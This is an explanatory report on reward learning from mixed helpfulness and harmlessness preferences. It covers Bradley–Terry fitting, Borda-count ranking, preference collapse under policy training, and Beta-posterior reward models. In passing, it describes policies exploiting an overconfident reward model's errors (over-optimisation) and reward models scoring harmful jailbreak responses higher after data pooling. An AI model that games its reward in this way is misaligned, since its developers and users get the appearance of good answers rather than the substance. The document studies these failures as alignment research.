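# Representing mixed preferences over several objectives in reward learning: Beta posteriors and Pareto methods

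## What is a mixed preference, and what does an ordinary reward model do with it?

Reward learning from comparisons trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at two of the system's outputs and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such marks to score any output, and further training pushes the system towards outputs with high scores. Developers use this method to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Helpfulness and harmlessness are two objectives, meaning qualities by which a judge can rate an answer, and they sometimes conflict. For example, the most useful answer to a question about picking locks would also help a burglar.

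A mixed preference is based on more than one objective. One person may weigh usefulness against risk before choosing, or some people may judge by usefulness and others by risk. In either case, an ordinary reward model represents the preference with a single number per answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on language model post-training, Lambert lists what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the judge's culture and the design of the interface the judge used.

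### From a comparison to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices to predict reward, while training the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) on the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

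*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same loop to OpenAI's GPT-3. The team first fine-tuned the model on answers that people had written. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to predict the winner of each pair. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model, now called the policy, to score highly on the reward model, while a penalty kept it close to its starting point. The KL coefficient, η, sets the strength of that penalty.

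What ties comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two answers and r for the score. The preference probability z, the chance that a judge prefers the first answer, is then

$$z = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. For a training pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

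$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is near zero when the winner already has a much higher score, and it grows with the gap when the loser has the higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, still gives this objective as the most common one for reward models, so "ordinary reward model" below means a Bradley–Terry model with one score per answer.

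Yes-or-no labels can preserve a split in opinion on a single pair if there are plenty of them. If a share p of the judgments favours the first answer, and the model predicts that preference with probability z, the average loss is −p log z − (1−p) log(1−z), which is lowest at z = p. With a 60/40 split, the model learns a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and reproduces the split. The difficulties lie in interpreting that number and in fitting many pairs at once.

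### Three answers, two objectives

Developers often put the mixture into the data themselves. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained some models on both. A reward model trained on the pooled data receives the prompt, the answers and the winner, but not which criterion the judge used. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affected a comparison but is absent from the training data. The judge's identity and a passing lapse of attention are other examples. In their formal model, the preference probability is an average over the hidden context, so different causes can produce the same z.

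Suppose a user asks a question that has both a legitimate and a dangerous use, and the system could give any of three answers.

| Answer | Content | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete, with every detail | 1 | 0 |
| B | Balanced: general information and safe alternatives | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | A refusal | 0 | 1 |

Judges base 60% of the comparisons on helpfulness, ranking A over B over C, and 40% on harmlessness, ranking C over B over A. Answer B resembles the responses OpenAI trained models to give in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which offer cautions, safe alternatives and whatever information the safety rules permit instead of a flat refusal.

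Every pair in this example splits 60/40, and no set of three scores can reproduce that. If A scores about 0.41 above B, and B about 0.41 above C, then A scores about 0.81 above C, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time instead of the observed 60%. When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts A about 0.27 above B and B about 0.27 above C, which predicts 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C (own arithmetic).

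Errors of three points are minor. A more serious problem is that the scores don't show that 40% of the judgments reverse the entire order. Careless judges who all mildly favoured A could have produced nearly the same scores. A policy that simply maximises the score will choose A, so the minority view will have no effect on its choice.

### Four ways to arrive at one half

At least four different situations can produce a probability near one half, and the comparison of A with C can illustrate them all.

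A single judge who gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight values A and C at 0.5 each and calls it a tie. One score per answer can express this, since equal scores mean a probability of one half, but the scores don't show the reason for the tie. Two answers that match on both objectives would get equal scores too. The strength of a judge's preference is also hard to recover. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) points out that two people can agree on which answer is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. A binary label records only which answer was preferred, and standard training methods then apply one fixed sensitivity to score differences across the whole dataset, as if every comparison were equally decisive.

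The second situation, which is common, is disagreement between judges who may each be quite sure. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked the individual annotations in two datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In the samples they examined by hand, most of the disagreement came from things like the length or complexity of an answer, an ambiguous prompt, or whether to comply or refuse, and comparatively little came from mistakes.

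How often judges agree depends partly on the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately, but 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. This fits the idea that people judge each objective similarly but weigh them differently, though narrower questions may simply be easier to answer consistently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) allows a closer look because it includes an overall preference and separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences for the same pairs. Instructions can also change the trade-off. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

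One score can represent the rate of disagreement on a pair, as the 60/40 calculation showed, but it can't show that the rate reflects disagreement. Trained reward models do not reliably get even the rate right. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. Both versions favoured one answer on divisive pairs about as strongly as on pairs where the annotators agreed. A larger public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs with strong agreement and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. This average can't fall below 0.5, because it always uses the probability of the answer the model favours. The likely reason, though this is a guess, is that four annotators per pair are far too few to estimate a split,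 so the network mostly extrapolates from similar pairs.

Third, a judge may find the two answers incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Improving one answer slightly shows how this differs from a tie. Suppose the helpfulness of A rises from 1 to 1.1. If A and C had been exactly equal, the improved A would now win. But a judge who could not rank a dangerous answer against a refusal will probably still be unable to. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows four replies to a comparison: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. A single score cannot represent the fourth reply, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Giving every answer a number thus assumes completeness, the axiom in decision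 theory that a person can rank any two options or declare them equal.

Data collection usually hides such cases. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say that they could not compare two clips, but dropped those pairs from the database. They counted a verdict of "equally good" as half a vote for each clip. Other designs force raters to favor one response. Lambert describes an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that had no neutral midpoint.

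Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that a judge who is forced to choose combines the two objectives with a weight that varies a little from one decision to the next. The judge may then choose A today and C tomorrow, and a learner that assumes one fixed score per answer treats this variation as noise. When the weight varies only slightly, the size of the noise is proportional to how far the two objectives disagree about the pair, so it is twice as large for A against C as for A against B (own arithmetic from their formula). If one answer is better on both objectives, the judge always chooses it. Asking the same person repeatedly could in principle distinguish this pattern from carelessness, which would also cause inconsistent choices on easy pairs. Benavoli and colleagues derive the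 consequences of this model mathematically but do not test it on human judges.

In the last situation, the reward model has seen no relevant comparisons. It may then give A and C similar scores by default, and a gap near zero again means a probability near one half, whatever the judges would prefer. The scores alone don't distinguish this from a well-supported tie. Christiano and colleagues estimated the uncertainty separately from the scores. They trained several reward predictors on different resamples of the data and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

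### A distribution over z, and a plane of outcomes

One remedy is to replace the single probability with a distribution over its possible values. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two positive shape parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to

$$z^{\alpha-1}(1-z)^{\beta-1}$$

The mean of a Beta(α, β) distribution is μ = α/(α+β), the expected preference probability. Its concentration, τ = α+β, sets how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean. Beta(1,1), Beta(50,50) and Beta(0.5,0.5) all have a mean of one half but different shapes. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value of z is equally plausible. Beta(50,50) is a narrow hump, with about 95% of its mass between 0.4 and 0.6. Beta(0.5,0.5) is U-shaped, with only 13% of its mass in that range and 41% below 0.1 or above 0.9 (own arithmetic).

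*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses Beta(1,1) to represent having no information about a pair. Its reward model outputs a Beta posterior whose mean is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. A Beta distribution can therefore distinguish a well-documented even split from a lack of information, which a single probability of 0.5 cannot do. It has no separate way to represent incomparable answers, because z is still the probability that one answer wins and the other loses.

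The other remedy keeps the objectives separate. If we plot helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, A sits at (1, 0), B at (0.4, 0.4) and C at (0, 1). One answer Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, because moving between any two of them gains on one objective and loses on the other. B would dominate an answer D at (0.3, 0.3), so a judge who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to choose D. The Pareto front is the set of answers that no other answer dominates, which here is A, B and C. B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (0.5, 0.5), and this matters when someone combines the two objectives in a weighted sum.

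## Where do several objectives turn into one winner?

Information is lost in two steps. Fitting the reward model discards the judges' reasons and leaves only a ranking of answers with small gaps between their scores. Training the policy can then turn those small gaps into a near-certain preference for the top answer. In the running example, A scores only 0.27 above B after fitting, yet a policy trained on these scores can give A more than nine times out of ten.

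### Fitting turns win rates into a ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context affects the comparisons, the fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. This is equivalent to ranking each answer by the sum of the shares of judgments in which it beats each rival. In the example, A gets two points from 60% of the judgments and none from the rest, an average of 1.2. B gets one point from all of them, for an average of 1.0, and C averages 0.8.

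The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the order in which judges see the two answers doesn't matter. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

The proof rests on the condition for the best fit, where a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. Write p(a,c) for the share of judgments that favour a over c. For each answer a, the condition is

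$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the total that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the total in the data. Adding one half to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, makes the left side the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all the answers, where t is a's score. This function of t is the same for every answer and rises with t, so an answer with a higher total must have a higher score. With A at d, B at 0 and C at −d, the condition for A is σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.2, which gives the gap of 0.27 (own arithmetic).

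Points don't depend on how much better one answer is than another. Suppose B improves from 0.4 to 0.9 on both objectives. Its average value, with helpfulness counting for 60% and harmlessness for 40%, rises from 0.4 to 0.9, well above A's 0.6. But every judge still ranks the three answers in the same order, so the data and the scores don't change and A still wins (own arithmetic). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that receives only the winners of comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

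The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when the hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each. A judge's lapses of attention might meet this condition, but a switch from helpfulness to harmlessness does not, because it lowers A and raises C at the same time.

It is unclear whether the average would be a better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority depends on that information. The fit ranks the information low because the majority, though only mildly annoyed by it, accounts for more of the comparisons. An average would rank it high. However, they warn that an average can give too much influence to people with extreme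 preferences.

The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose we add answer D from the previous section, at (0.3, 0.3), which B beats on both objectives. Judges who go by helpfulness now rank A, B, D, C, and judges who go by harmlessness rank C, B, D, A. B's total rises to 2.0 and A's only to 1.8, so B gets the top score. No judge has changed how they rank A, B and C against each other, and A still beats each rival in 60% of the judgments (own arithmetic).

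Judges can manipulate this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the harmlessness judges in the original three-answer example pretended to prefer B to C, B would get 1.4 points and A would get 1.2 (own arithmetic). Those judges would then get the compromise instead of their last choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on trained networks. They fitted one reward model to Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, one to its harmlessness comparisons and one to both. They then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

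| Training comparisons | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness comparisons rejected nearly all the harmful responses but judged helpfulness no better than chance. After pooling, a quarter of the harmful responses won. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, because the network was trained on limited data and tested on unusual prompts, conditions far from those the theorem assumes.

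### Policy training widens the gaps

With π₀ as the starting policy, the usual training objective for a single prompt is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\eta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of distance that is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. To find the maximum, define

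$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\eta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into η log Z minus η times the KL divergence between π and π*. Only the divergence depends on π, so the best policy is π* itself: the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/η) and rescaled.

Dividing by a small η magnifies every gap. The table shows this report's own calculations, which apply the formula to the fitted scores with a starting policy that gives A, B and C equally often.

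| KL coefficient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 42.7% | 32.5% | 24.8% |
| η = 0.5 | 52.1% | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| η = 0.1 | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For any two answers, the formula multiplies the starting odds by the preference odds raised to the power 1/η. At η = 0.1, this is the tenth power, so a pair that the reward model fits exactly at 60/40 ends up at 58 to 1. The policy can also magnify the effect of which answers are in the pool. Including D, which nobody would choose, reverses the outcome, and the same calculation at η = 0.1 gives B about 90% of the time and A about 10% (own arithmetic).

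Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the whole procedure of fitting and policy training.)

Their main concern is the starting policy, which can produce collapse even when η = 1 and the reward model is perfect. Suppose the starting policy refuses 99 times for every time it gives A, and judges prefer A to a refusal by 60 to 40. At η = 1, the trained policy gives A only 1.5% of the time when the choice is between these two (own arithmetic). The majority's preferred answer nearly disappears, so a skewed starting policy can override the majority as well as the minority. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove this dependence.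 Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't change the target.

To see how common such skew is, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from language models built on the open models OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, then computed how each starting policy divided its probability between the two responses. One response usually had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preference probabilities were much more evenly spread. Length may be part of the reason. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

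This evidence is about individual texts, so it is weaker evidence about viewpoints. A policy can word a refusal in thousands of ways, so it may refuse often even if each wording is far less probable than one particular short answer.

### A penalty that keeps the proportions

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences. Their target gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two answers to many. Write πᵢ for the probability of answer i and R for an unknown function to add to the reward. The policy should maximise the sum of πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)) while the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, every answer satisfies

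$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_i R'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}$$

On target, rᵢ equals log πᵢ plus a constant. The terms R + πR′ are the derivative of πR, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big(\pi R(\pi)\big)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

Integrating and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants add the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does, so they can be dropped. The remaining term, −log π, gives a bonus to improbable answers, and its average is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of variety. The new objective equals the usual one with η = 1 and a uniform starting policy. In the running example, it gives the first row of the table above.

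The method produced gibberish when applied directly to language models. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model was not trained on anything like them, so the bonus for variety pushes the policy towards them. The OPT model's output had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty (perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to its own text). Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the bonus only to responses that were probable enough under the starting policy, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

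They tested this version on public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses. At η = 1, they report that the average fell from 2.23 under the usual penalty to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its responses more than doubled in length. With the equivalent of η = 0.1, the divergence fell less, from 1.53 to 1.33 at best, and the target was already the magnified version of the preferences.

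These numbers are still far from a match. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of only 0.69 on that pair (own arithmetic). The divergence is also measured against the reward model, so if fitting has turned a 60/40 split into 57/43, as it does for A and B, a policy that matches perfectly reproduces 57/43 rather than the original 60/40.

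### When choosing a winner is legitimate

Many theorists in social choice, the study of how groups combine their preferences, want a voting rule to pick the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every rival by majority, whenever one exists. The Borda count doesn't always do so, as the example with D showed. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that training on human feedback works so well despite this flaw because of how developers collect labels.

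They assume that each pair of answers receives exactly one label, so every win rate in the data is 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count is the number of comparisons it has won. A Condorcet winner gets the top score because it is the only answer that has won all its comparisons. If the majorities form a complete ranking, the fit recovers that ranking too.

The theorem's weakness is that each "majority" consists of one label. In the running example, A is the Condorcet winner among the judgments. But if a separate randomly chosen judge labels each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. If one judge labels all three, A wins 60% of the time and C wins 40% (own arithmetic). The theorem guarantees that the fit finds the winner in the labels, which may not be the winner in the population. A network that learns from many similar prompts probably also averages over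 their labels, which would bring back fractional win rates and the Borda count.

For data with several labels per pair, Xiao, Shi and colleagues propose replacing them with one majority label before fitting. The scores then rank answers by the number of rivals they beat, known as the Copeland rule. In the example with D, A ranks first again. However, this method treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%.

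The same paper then argues that a single winner isn't enough for a system that generates text, because always giving the winning answer ignores everyone who disagreed. It proposes dividing the judges into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley–Terry model, then averaging the groups' ideal policies, weighted by group size. Ordinary reward modelling can miss this target. In the running example, the target policy gives A 60% of the time, C 40% of the time and B never, because B is nobody's first choice (own arithmetic). This represents both groups faithfully but never offers B, the compromise. A developer therefore has to choose between representing the groups in proportion and offering a compromise.

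Sampling in proportion can also defeat the purpose of an objective. If a policy gives A 60% of the time and refuses otherwise, someone who asks the question three times has a 94% chance of getting the full details (own arithmetic), so the refusals do very little for the judges who cared about harmlessness. But if someone asks for a drink suggestion, answering "coffee" sometimes and "tea" at other times harms nobody. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts like that, where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion.

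Choosing one winner is easy to justify when the disagreement is mostly error, or when one answer is at least as good as the others on every objective. When the objectives really conflict, choosing one winner is legitimate if somebody has decided how much each objective should count and can defend that decision. An ordinary reward model picks a winner even if nobody has made that decision. In the running example, A wins because 60% of the comparisons used helpfulness, and that share may only reflect how the developer spent the labelling budget.

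The timing of the choice also matters. A developer with separate records of the two objectives could choose A for a locksmiths' training service, B for a general assistant and C for a children's app. Once the developer fits one score to the pooled comparisons, all three products get the same ranking. If the starting policy is uniform, changing η changes only the size of A's lead. The scores also can't help the developer decide whose opinion to ask for next, because they don't separate carelessness from disagreement.

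## How does a Beta posterior represent a preference between two answers?

A Beta posterior represents a preference with two numbers, a mean μ, which is the ordinary preference probability, and a concentration τ. Hong and colleagues call their version Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM). "In-context" refers to demonstrations, example comparisons that a user places in the reward model's input to show which preference to apply. A developer could show the same trained model helpfulness comparisons for one product and harmlessness comparisons for another.

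### Two outputs per answer

The last layer of an ordinary reward model turns the network's internal state into one score. ICRM's last layer has two outputs: a utility u, which plays the part of the ordinary score, and a confidence score s. Both depend on the prompt, the answer and the demonstrations. For a pair of answers, the model computes

$$\mu=\sigma(u_1-u_2),\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Softplus}(s_1)+\mathrm{Softplus}(s_2)+1$$

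$$\alpha=\mu\tau,\qquad \beta=(1-\mu)\tau$$

Softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ) turns any real number into a positive number. Swapping the two answers changes μ to 1 − μ and leaves τ unchanged, so the belief about C against A is the mirror image of the belief about A against C.

Suppose A's utility is 0.41 above C's, which makes μ equal to 0.6. If the two Softplus terms add up to 9, then τ is 10 and the posterior is Beta(6, 4). This gives a 25% chance that z is below one half, in which case most judgments would favour C. If the terms add up to 99, the posterior is Beta(60, 40) and that chance drops to about 2% (own arithmetic). A Bradley–Terry model gives 0.6 in both cases.

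The network processes each answer separately, so an answer contributes the same amount to τ in every comparison. This makes conflicts between objectives difficult to represent, because a conflict depends on which two answers are compared. Let A′ and C′ be badly written copies of A and C. Suppose that comparing A with C, or A′ with C′, involves a hard trade-off, while comparing A with A′, or C with C′, is easy. Then τ should be low for both hard pairs and high for both easy ones. But under the formula, the τ values of the two hard pairs must add up to the same total as those of the two easy pairs (own derivation).

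### How demonstrations change the output

Each demonstration consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The new prompt and the answer to score follow the last demonstration. The template contains no instructions, so the model has to infer the preference from the examples. Its weights stay fixed, but the demonstrations change the internal state from which the last layer computes u and s, and therefore change μ and τ. To steer the model towards harmlessness, a user could show it several comparisons in which a refusal was chosen over a dangerous answer. C's utility should then rise relative to A's.

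The network learns this skill during training. Hong and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a public mixture of comparison datasets, including one on safety. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 other comparisons before each training pair, assuming that each dataset follows one consistent preference. One pass over the data took 512 updates on four GPUs. After training, switching to another preference only requires changing the input text.

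Adding demonstrations to an existing reward model's prompt doesn't have the same effect. Hong and colleagues tried it with two released models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A Bradley–Terry model fell from 70.2% without demonstrations to 67.8% with 64, whereas ICRM rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. ICRM therefore needed many demonstrations to match the Bradley–Terry model without any. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the Beta distribution from that of training with demonstrations.

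### The loss, term by term

In principle, Bayes' rule gives the posterior: start from a prior belief about z, given the demonstrations, and update it on the observed winner. Nobody can write that prior down, because it depends on how the network processes the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues therefore train the network to output an approximate posterior q directly, and they use the flat Beta(1,1) as a stand-in for the prior. Fitting an approximation in this way is what "variational" means. With the winner listed first and N demonstrations in the input, the loss for one pair is

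$$L=-\mathbb{E}_q[\log z]+\lambda(N)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big),\qquad \lambda(N)=\frac{\lambda}{N}$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, measures how badly q predicts the observed winner. The Bradley–Terry loss takes the negative logarithm of a single probability, and this term averages it over all the values of z that q considers possible. For a Beta distribution, the average is

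$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log z]=\psi(\alpha+\beta)-\psi(\alpha)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When α and β are whole numbers, this is just the sum 1/α + 1/(α+1) + … + 1/(α+β−1). Beta(1,1) gives 1, and Beta(50,50) gives about 0.70. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69 for both, since both have a mean of one half (own arithmetic).

Spread in z raises the average of −log z because −log z rises steeply as z approaches zero, so occasional low values add more to the average than high values subtract. The reconstruction term is therefore lower when the mean is high and the distribution is narrow. Minimising this term alone would push μ towards 1 and τ towards infinity.

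The KL penalty holds both back. It measures how far q has moved from the flat prior:

$$\log\frac{\Gamma(\tau)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}+(\alpha-1)\psi(\alpha)+(\beta-1)\psi(\beta)-(\tau-2)\psi(\tau)$$

The weight λ(N) shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, which allows the model to make more confident predictions. This λ is used in training the reward model and is separate from the KL coefficient η used in policy training. Hong and colleagues use λ = 0.1 in their benchmark tests.

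The following table shows how the two terms trade off for four candidate posteriors, with λ = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

| Posterior | Reconstruction | KL penalty, unweighted | Loss at N = 1 | Loss at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Beta(11, 1) | 0.091 | 1.489 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| Beta(110, 10) | 0.087 | 2.291 | 0.317 | 0.102 |
| Beta(161, 1) | 0.006 | 4.088 | 0.415 | 0.032 |

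Beta(11, 1) and Beta(110, 10) have the same mean, 0.917. Tightening the distribution around that mean hardly improves the prediction but increases the penalty considerably, so the wider distribution, Beta(11, 1), scores better at N = 1.

### Where the loss is lowest

Hong and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 shows that for any fixed pair and any fixed set of demonstrations, the loss has exactly one minimum, at a mean strictly between 0 and 1 and a finite concentration. With the flat prior, the minimum is

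$$q^*=\mathrm{Beta}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda(N)},\;1\Big)$$

The proof rewrites the whole loss as a single KL divergence. The flat prior has density 1 everywhere, so the penalty is the average of log q(z) under q, and both terms fit inside one average:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\lambda(N)\log q(z)-\log z\big]=\lambda(N)\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{z^{1/\lambda(N)}}\right]$$

The denominator has the shape of a Beta density. Its area between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + 1/λ(N)), so multiplying it by 1 + 1/λ(N) gives the density of q* exactly. Substituting this in, we get

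$$L=\lambda(N)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\lambda(N)\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda(N)}\Big)$$

The second part doesn't depend on q. The first is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, which completes the proof.

With λ = 0.1 and one demonstration, the optimum is Beta(11, 1), with μ = 0.917 and τ = 12. With 16 demonstrations it is Beta(161, 1), with μ = 0.994 and τ = 162.

These distributions can be read as vote counts. After one win, Bayes' rule updates Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1), which is what the formula gives when λ(N) = 1. A smaller λ(N) has the same effect as counting that win several times, 10 times at N = 1 and 160 times at N = 16. *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (2020), which inspired the loss, uses the same logic for classifiers. Its prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two categories, and its target posterior adds each label's count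 to the prior's parameters. In ICRM, a label's weight depends on λ and on how many demonstrations precede the pair.

When every judge labels a pair the same way, the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum, because widening the gap between the scores always lowers it further. By the theorem, ICRM's optimum instead has a finite gap of log(1 + 1/λ(N)), which is 2.4 at N = 1 and 5.1 at N = 16 (own arithmetic).

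According to a lemma in the same paper, the penalty's pressure against a wider gap grows like λ(N)/((1−μ)τ) as μ approaches 1 with τ held finite, which stops the gap from widening. In the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the pressure towards a wider gap fades in proportion to 1 − μ but never reverses.

The proof doesn't fully support Hong and colleagues' claim that the theorem protects against over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the errors of an overconfident reward model. The theorem covers one training pair at a time and lets μ and τ take any values, whereas a network shares its weights across all pairs. Capping confidence on training pairs also doesn't limit how wrong the scores can be for strange answers the policy finds later.

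### When the labels disagree

The theorem assumes that the same answer always wins. A mixed preference needs an extension, which the paper doesn't give but which follows from the same algebra (own derivation). Suppose that judges prefer A to C in a share p of cases, with the same demonstrations in the input each time. When C wins, the reconstruction term involves log(1 − z) instead of log z. The penalty stays the same because the flat prior is symmetric. The average loss is then

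$$-p\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log z]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-z)]+\lambda(N)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big)$$

Dividing by λ(N) and collecting everything inside one logarithm, as before, puts the product of z^{p/λ(N)} and (1−z)^{(1−p)/λ(N)} in the denominator. This again has the shape of a Beta density, so the optimum is

$$q^*=\mathrm{Beta}\Big(1+\frac{p}{\lambda(N)},\;1+\frac{1-p}{\lambda(N)}\Big)$$

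With p = 0.7 and λ(N) = 0.1, this is Beta(8, 4). Its peak is at 0.7, and its mean is 0.667 because the prior pulls it towards one half. For the 60/40 split of the running example, one demonstration gives Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.583, and sixteen give Beta(97, 65), with a mean of 0.599.

The loss preserves a split on a single pair, as the Bradley–Terry loss does, apart from the small pull towards one half. The posterior adds a concentration, but at the optimum this equals 2 + 1/λ(N) regardless of p or the number of labels for the pair, so it is doubtful that τ measures evidence. Both parameters are at least 1, so the optimal posterior is never U-shaped, even when the judges form two camps that are each certain of their choice.

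The posterior mean μ still comes from one utility per answer, so, like the Bradley–Terry model, it cannot fit three 60/40 pairs at once. At N = 1, a mean of 0.583 for A over B and for B over C requires a utility gap of about 0.34 in each pair. The gap between A and C is then about 0.67, which makes μ for that pair 0.66 instead of 0.583 (own arithmetic).

Demonstrations can get around this by revealing the hidden context. With eight demonstrations and λ = 0.1, the best posterior for A against C is Beta(49, 33) if the demonstrations give no hint of the judge's criterion. If they all come from judges who go by helpfulness, A wins every time and the best posterior is Beta(81, 1). If they all come from judges who go by harmlessness, it is Beta(1, 81) (own arithmetic). The demonstrations thus separate one mixed preference into two clear ones. The order of the three answers can also reverse from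 one set of demonstrations to the other, which no fixed set of scores allows.

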